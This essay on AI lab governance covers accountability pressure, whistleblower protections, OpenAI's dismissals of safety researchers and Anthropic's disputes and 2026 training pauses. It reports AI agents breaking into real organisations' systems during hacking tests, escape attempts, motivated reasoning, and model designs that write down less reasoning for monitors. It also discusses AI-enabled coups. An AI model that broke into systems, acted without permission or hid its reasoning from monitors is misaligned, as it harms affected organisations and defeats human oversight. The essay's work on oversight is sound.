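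In *Do the Right Thing*, account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When they were held accountable, they sometimes emphasised information that the people they answered to would accept, even when other information was more accurate. AI researchers are probably closer to these professionals than to the students with an unknown audience, because they usually know whether their chief executive wants to launch.

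A later forecasting tournament complicates the advice to ask people about their reasoning. Over ten months, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, although the second group gave explanations that were more useful to other people. An overseer should therefore score predictions that can soon be checked, such as how a model will do on next month's tests. Nobody can wait to see whether a rare catastrophe happens, so the overseer has to judge predictions about it by their reasoning alone.

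### Scientists whose grants Congress attacked

In July 2003 a Republican congressman, Patrick Toomey, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, including four for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his proposal by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH to justify ten grants, and a committee staffer mistakenly sent it a list of more than 250. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all, and no scientist on the list lost funding.

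For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists about what they had done since, then invited all 162 to complete a survey, and 82 did. Of these, 51% said they had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later NIH applications. In answer to another question, 24% said they had done more than change wording, including 17% who had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% who had reframed them, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Four scientists changed jobs because of the controversy, although it had cost them no money.

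Most of the changes in wording left the research itself the same. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one scientist explained. But the new wording made the research harder to find. Kempner couldn't search the NIH's database by keyword to check whether funding for the subject had fallen, because the scientists had deleted the keywords. Anyone who counts an AI lab's papers on a sensitive topic will have the same problem, and should also read a sample of the lab's other papers.

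The 24% is about 20 people. If none of the 80 scientists who didn't respond had changed their research, the share among all 162 would be about 12%, and if all of them had, about 62%. Non-respondents could have been more frightened or less affected than those who responded. Three declined because they feared that someone would subpoena the data, while eight of those Kempner contacted were keen to take part. Respondents were also recalling decisions from the previous two or three years, and Kempner had no comparison group to show how many would have changed topics anyway. She concludes that her study can't demonstrate cause and effect.

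Such pressure can come from peers as well as officials. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey of American academics in which between 4% and 11% had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research, while 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. An assessor who looks only for formal punishments would miss most of this pressure.

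### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's managers worried about the company's reputation before most employees had heard of the contract. The New York Times later published emails in which Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when announcing the contract. Li told the newspaper that working on a project to weaponise AI would be deeply against her principles. Her email advised colleagues on how to describe the work and did not propose changing it.

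Google's contract became public in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter demanding that the company withdraw, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. In June it told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

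The protest is the most likely cause of the withdrawal. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. She had valued the contract at only $9 million, but internal emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year, so withdrawing may have been expensive.

The protest led Google to avoid the work, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest mainly changed who did the work. Google's principles could have led to more careful decisions about later contracts, but only while the company continued to support them. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons, arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

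### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In Anthropic's case, a customer demanded fewer restrictions. The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses", and that Amodei refused on 26 February.

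Officials had reportedly threatened to cut ties and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry (Kanchwala, 2026, *We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request*). Amodei did not object to military work in general. He began his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) by pointing out that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

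President Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim". In August the court ruled that the government had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

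On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the military needed. This is a legitimate worry for a military that relies on a supplier's software. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

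Anthropic kept the two prohibitions despite the pressure. The Pentagon stopped using Claude, and OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the department. Amodei's refusal may have reflected his principles, but it may also have helped Anthropic's reputation among employees and other customers. Outsiders can't separate these motives, and an overseer may not need to if the restrictions remain in place.

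Timing alone is poor evidence that political pressure caused a policy change. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its promise to pause took effect on the day Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Amodei, but the staff member who led the rewrite wrote that they had been pushing for the change for about a year.

The dispute may have had more effect on other labs. After the appeals court's ruling, a company with military customers has a financial reason to avoid building its own limits into a model, even if its motives are good. An assessor at such a company could ask whether anyone has, since February, dropped research on how models should refuse military requests, and if so, who decided to drop it.

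### Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026

The dates suggest that Anthropic's pauses were not a response to bad publicity, although they can look like one. The table draws on two Anthropic posts, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and froze changes to its reinforcement learning (RL) environments for about a month |
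| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests and stopped them the same day |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems |
| 4 August | Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident with an Anthropic model |
| 31 August | Anthropic announced that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and that most RL had resumed |

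The staff transfers began more than three months before the July incidents, so the incidents cannot have prompted them. Anthropic's stated reasons include its growing use of agents and the risk that attackers would try to steal its Mythos model. It froze the RL environments, the simulated tasks that models train on, because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could fix them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

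Anthropic also stopped its hacking tests a week before the public heard about its incidents, so criticism of those incidents can't explain the decision. But managers may have expected criticism after seeing the reaction to OpenAI. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate, and Anthropic found a real problem.

The pause in RL is harder to explain. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes several other pressures at the time. More than 1,100 employees of leading labs had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, and some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI were also reportedly preparing to go public, and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety.

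Still, the pause probably wasn't mainly for show. Anthropic announced it only when most of the training had resumed, so it gained little publicity while the pause lasted. The company used the time to build a program that detects and blocks attempts to escape, and kept some environments closed until staff could review them by hand. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the announcement, judged that the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in hacking tests. It also noted that neither company had stopped everything. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its announcement, though in the commentary's view the model had finished training well before.

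Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed during August. On 30 July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's. By 31 August it also blamed two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Further analysis, the British incident or outside criticism could explain the change. An assessor with access to the drafts could find out who proposed each version and what evidence they had.

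Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of these details, as they had to take OpenAI's for its account of Astra. Anthropic did say, however, that it planned an independent review by METR. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

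### Applying pressure without distorting the answer

Overseers put pressure on researchers too, and can reduce the damage by asking for reasons before anyone makes a decision. The people who tested a model should each write down what they found, how confident they are and what would change their minds, before they see one another's answers and before the lab leader recommends a launch. If a director asks for reasons only after the company has announced a launch date, the staff are in the same position as the students who had already stated their views, and will probably defend the decision.

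Directors should avoid signalling which answer they want, and the chair should speak last. If a director asks after a scandal, "Can we tell the press that this is fixed?", everyone in the room will know the preferred reply. It would be better to ask what the team has checked and what it hasn't. Conversely, staff may exaggerate a danger to please an overseer known for worrying about AI. A reviewer whose opinions the staff don't know can help in both cases.

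Rewarding disclosure is harder, because the lab that searches most thoroughly for incidents will usually appear to have the most. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A lab that reviewed none of its runs would have had no incidents to report. Officials and journalists who compare labs should therefore ask how many runs each one reviewed, and treat a lab that can't answer as worse than one that reports a few incidents.

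If a lab's directors cut a team's bonus for each incident it reports, they can teach the team to hide incidents. They could instead pay teams to search thoroughly, and reduce but not waive the penalty when a team promptly reports its own failure. Regulators could reduce penalties for companies in the same way.

Avoidance takes longer to appear, so an assessor should return about a year after a controversy and compare the team's projects with its old research plan. If a subject has disappeared, the people who used to work on it may have lost interest, found the answer, or decided it wasn't worth the controversy.

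## Protecting staff who object or report

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account is from a letter to Sam Altman by 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, who cite The New York Times. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. If the account is accurate, staff reported the weakness in time to fix it, but to executives who were trying to meet a launch schedule.

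Staff can also refuse to do the work. The threat of mass resignations brought Altman back in November 2023, and employees' protests ended Google's part in Project Maven. A single engineer who won't start an unmonitored training run has less power, but the manager must then find somebody else or explain why the run is safe. An employee who objects alone may lose their job, their unvested shares and, in some cases, the right to stay in the country. Overseers can greatly reduce these risks.

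### Designing a reporting channel

Most problems should go first to the manager who can fix them. Staff also need someone outside that manager's chain to report to, or a complaint about a rushed test will go to the person who rushed it. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 let staff report breaches anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and gave them a separate route to the board for reports about that officer. In a lab with internal audit, the head of audit would be a better choice, because auditors already report to the directors. A lab's lawyers should not be the only people who receive reports, since they may later have to defend the lab against the person who made the report.

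Anonymity encourages reports but is hard to provide in a small team. If only five people knew that somebody had switched off a monitor, their manager can probably guess which of them complained. An outside firm can keep the reporter's name confidential and pass questions and answers between the reporter and investigators, who then have more to work with than one unsigned note. Auditors can also request the monitor's logs as part of a routine check, which avoids revealing that anyone reported it.

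European rules give employers seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the whistleblower what they have done about it. Those deadlines suit an inquiry into expenses but not a report about AI work in progress, because agents can do serious harm within days, as they did at Hugging Face. Such a report should reach someone who can stop the work within hours of being made. If that person lets the work continue, they should record the reason. A lab could also let on-call staff pause an agent test until a named reviewer has looked at it. Some pauses will be unnecessary, and managers shouldn't hold those against anyone who acted in good faith.

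Retaliation can be as subtle as a smaller bonus or a move to a dull project. For the most serious forms, a board committee could require its approval before managers dismiss or demote anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. The committee should see the evidence and learn how managers treated other staff for the same conduct. The rule should not grant immunity, because someone who stole a model's weights could then escape punishment by filing a complaint the day before.

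At least one non-executive director should accept reports directly, and the whole board should regularly see a list of those that are unresolved. A private chat with a director is a poor substitute for a report because it leaves no record and nobody has to reply.

Staff should be free to approach a regulator without the company's permission, because the company could otherwise block complaints about itself. Contact with outside assessors needs more detailed rules, because a company can reasonably withhold some designs from assessors.

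### What the number of reports can tell a board

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), gives directors a reason to doubt that a low number of hotline reports is a good sign. Stubben and Welch obtained records of more than a million reports by employees of American public companies from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for other businesses. They compared how much each company's staff used the system with the company's later legal troubles. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

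This doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because companies weren't randomly assigned to receive more of them. A company with honest managers may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer laws. At a badly run company, staff may be too frightened to use the hotline and go straight to a lawyer. The researchers could adjust for factors such as company size, but not fully for managers' character. All the companies already had a system from the same provider, so the study can't show what would happen if a company without one introduced it. The study also measured ordinary lawsuits, which are a poor guide to rare disasters.

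The study is still a good reason not to set a target of fewer reports. If a lab receives many reports of expense fraud but none of safety problems, directors should find out whether staff trust the channel with safety concerns. A sudden drop in reports after someone's dismissal is another warning sign.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

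In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, set up an anonymous route to directors, regulators and independent experts, and support open discussion. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other routes had failed. The signatories did accept that companies could protect trade secrets.

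OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, that April. He says the company objected to a document that he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with outside researchers for comment. He also says the company had earlier warned him for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported another disputed dismissal, that of Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI vice president in charge of product policy. OpenAI had dismissed her in January, within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had also raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denies the allegation. Sayidali and colleagues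 point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. A company that investigates itself in private will also find it hard to prove that the dismissal was not retaliatory.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the attack, and was trying to get rival labs to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. Employees of leading labs used the term in the open letter they signed that summer.

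All three had warned colleagues about new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Monitors depend on that written reasoning. In August Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to pursue such designs. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

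On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

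On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups, including the Safety Advisory Group (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that they worried former colleagues were now afraid to speak (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They urged OpenAI to admit embedded assessors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk to outside experts.

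OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The Indian Express (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the company agreed that protecting monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

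| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | Their safety work and contacts with outsiders were the real reason |
| What did it tell them? | It has not said publicly | Korbak: it objected to how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni: he spoke too much to outside safety groups |
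| Did they share secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside |
| Did Signal matter? | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason; she had asked it to remove her access, opened one message by mistake and reported it |

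Neither account is easy to dismiss. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate and had tolerated a lot of public criticism from these researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But the company dismissed three of its most prominent internal critics at once and has not publicly identified the information they mishandled. Its comment about Wang's email also leaves unclear what she did wrong.

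In their letter of 29 October, the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published any answers by early December.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI announced METR as one of four assessors, although with a narrower assignment than METR had wanted. Korbak's claim that former colleagues are afraid to raise concerns is harder to check from outside. OpenAI's directors could check it by comparing the number of safety reports in the three months before and after the dismissals, and by having an outside firm survey the safety teams.

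### What written rules would have settled

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to publish rules on contact with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Such rules could have prevented much of the dispute.

The simplest rule would have named the apps that staff could use with METR and Redwood, and how long they had to keep their messages. It would then have been clear whether Korbak's use of Signal was allowed. A rule against disappearing messages would also have protected him, because an investigator could have read the whole conversation and checked whether it contained secrets.

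A different rule could have listed the subjects that staff must not discuss. In October Anthropic told employees to share information with METR's embedded staff, except in certain categories such as "model architectures". That exception is inconvenient for assessors, since a model's internal design can determine how much of its reasoning anyone can read. But employees at least know what they can't share. Staff who think an assessor needs to know about a restricted design could ask the board's safety committee for permission to share it.

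Permission should also be in writing. Balesni says he was allowed to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and a one-line approval naming the document and the recipient would let others check whether he kept to it. For accidental access like Wang's, a lab could promise not to punish anyone who reports it within a day and does not use what they read. It should also give its IT staff a deadline for removing access that nobody needs.

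To settle OpenAI's motive, which no rule would have done, someone independent would have to compare the three with other employees who had broken the same rules. If 30 others had used unapproved apps with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated the three differently. The Safety and Security Committee could hire a lawyer to make that comparison and publish the conclusion without revealing the secrets. The three addressed their letter to the committee, which does not seem to have said publicly whether it asked for the investigators' file.

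### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some staff at frontier labs since January 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect more people across the country, but Congress has not passed it.

| | California's SB 53 | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
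| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 itself | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people at the company with authority over them or power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and colleagues with power to act |
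| What they can win | Court orders and lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell directors and officers about reports at least quarterly. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This burden of proof matters in cases like Beiermeister's, where the company knows more about its reasons than the employee does.

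Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. Someone who warned in May 2026 that nobody was monitoring OpenAI's agents might have struggled to meet it. But if OpenAI promised such monitoring in its published framework, they could have reported a breach of SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks. Staff outside safety roles can't use these protections and have to rely on California's general law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that are legal.

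The federal bill would also protect employees outside safety roles, and their reports would not have to concern a catastrophic risk. Its sponsors said companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged reports, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). No contract could remove the bill's protections, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration. An employee would complain to the labour secretary first, and could go to a federal court if the secretary made no final decision within 180 days.

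Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to speed up the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins.

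The bill's wording also has a weakness. An employee can report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by an advocacy group that supports the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting the phrase. They also recommend protecting staff who report breaches of state AI laws or refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

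Another gap is that double back pay may not cover unvested shares. A researcher on $300,000 a year who is unlawfully dismissed and out of work for a year might also lose $2 million in unvested shares. Double back pay would come to $600,000, and the researcher would have to persuade a court to include the shares. Gitau and colleagues would name shares explicitly and add a fine of up to 1% of the company's worldwide revenue, or up to $400 million for a company with revenue of $40 billion. They would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the company could show otherwise.

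Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 would fully cover the October dismissals. The three staff may have had protection for the concerns they raised inside OpenAI, but neither measure lists an outside assessor such as METR among the people staff can tell. The federal bill would also probably not protect METR's own staff if a lab retaliated against them, because they are neither employees nor paid contractors of the labs they examine. Congress could close both gaps by covering anyone with authorised access to a non-public model and adding approved assessors to the list of people who can receive reports.

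### When AI does the work

All these protections assume that a lab leader needs employees. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove that need. People who try to seize power have usually depended on soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse, resign or warn others. If AI systems can do the same work and obey whoever controls them, a leader no longer needs those people's cooperation. The paper is mainly about threats to governments, but this could happen in a lab before most other places, because its leader has early access to the most capable models.

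Suppose a leader wants to run a dangerous experiment in secret. If 100 employees have to know about it and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten employees have to know, the chance drops to about 18%. These figures are rough because real employees influence each other, but they show how much less likely a report becomes when fewer people know, even if each person is just as willing to report.

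Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It had earlier said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. These figures make the argument more urgent, but they don't show that Anthropic's staff have lost a quarter of their influence. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. An engineer who supervises ten agents may have more power to stop a project than one who writes a small part of it. The danger grows when supervision becomes a formality, or when so few people supervise the work that a leader can easily replace those who object.

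One objection is that AI systems can refuse too. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even by Anthropic. This could be a valuable safeguard, since every copy of a model that refuses would do the same. But the people it is supposed to restrain also control its training, and labs already keep versions for testing that rarely refuse. Overseers also wouldn't want agents to break rules or contact outsiders whenever they disagreed with an instruction, because agents caused so much trouble in 2026 by acting without permission. It would be safer for an agent to decline and send its reason to someone outside the project.

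Another objection is that agents leave better records than people do. A board could keep every instruction a leader gives to agents, but it can't record every conversation the leader has with staff. This helps only if the leader can't delete the logs and somebody independent reads them. Otherwise, the lab would lose its human witnesses without getting better oversight.

Directors can ask each year how many people would have to cooperate to start the lab's largest training run, switch off its monitors or copy a model's weights. If the number has fallen, say from 40 to six, the board could require two people who report to different executives to approve each of these actions, and bar either executive from dismissing them without the board's consent.
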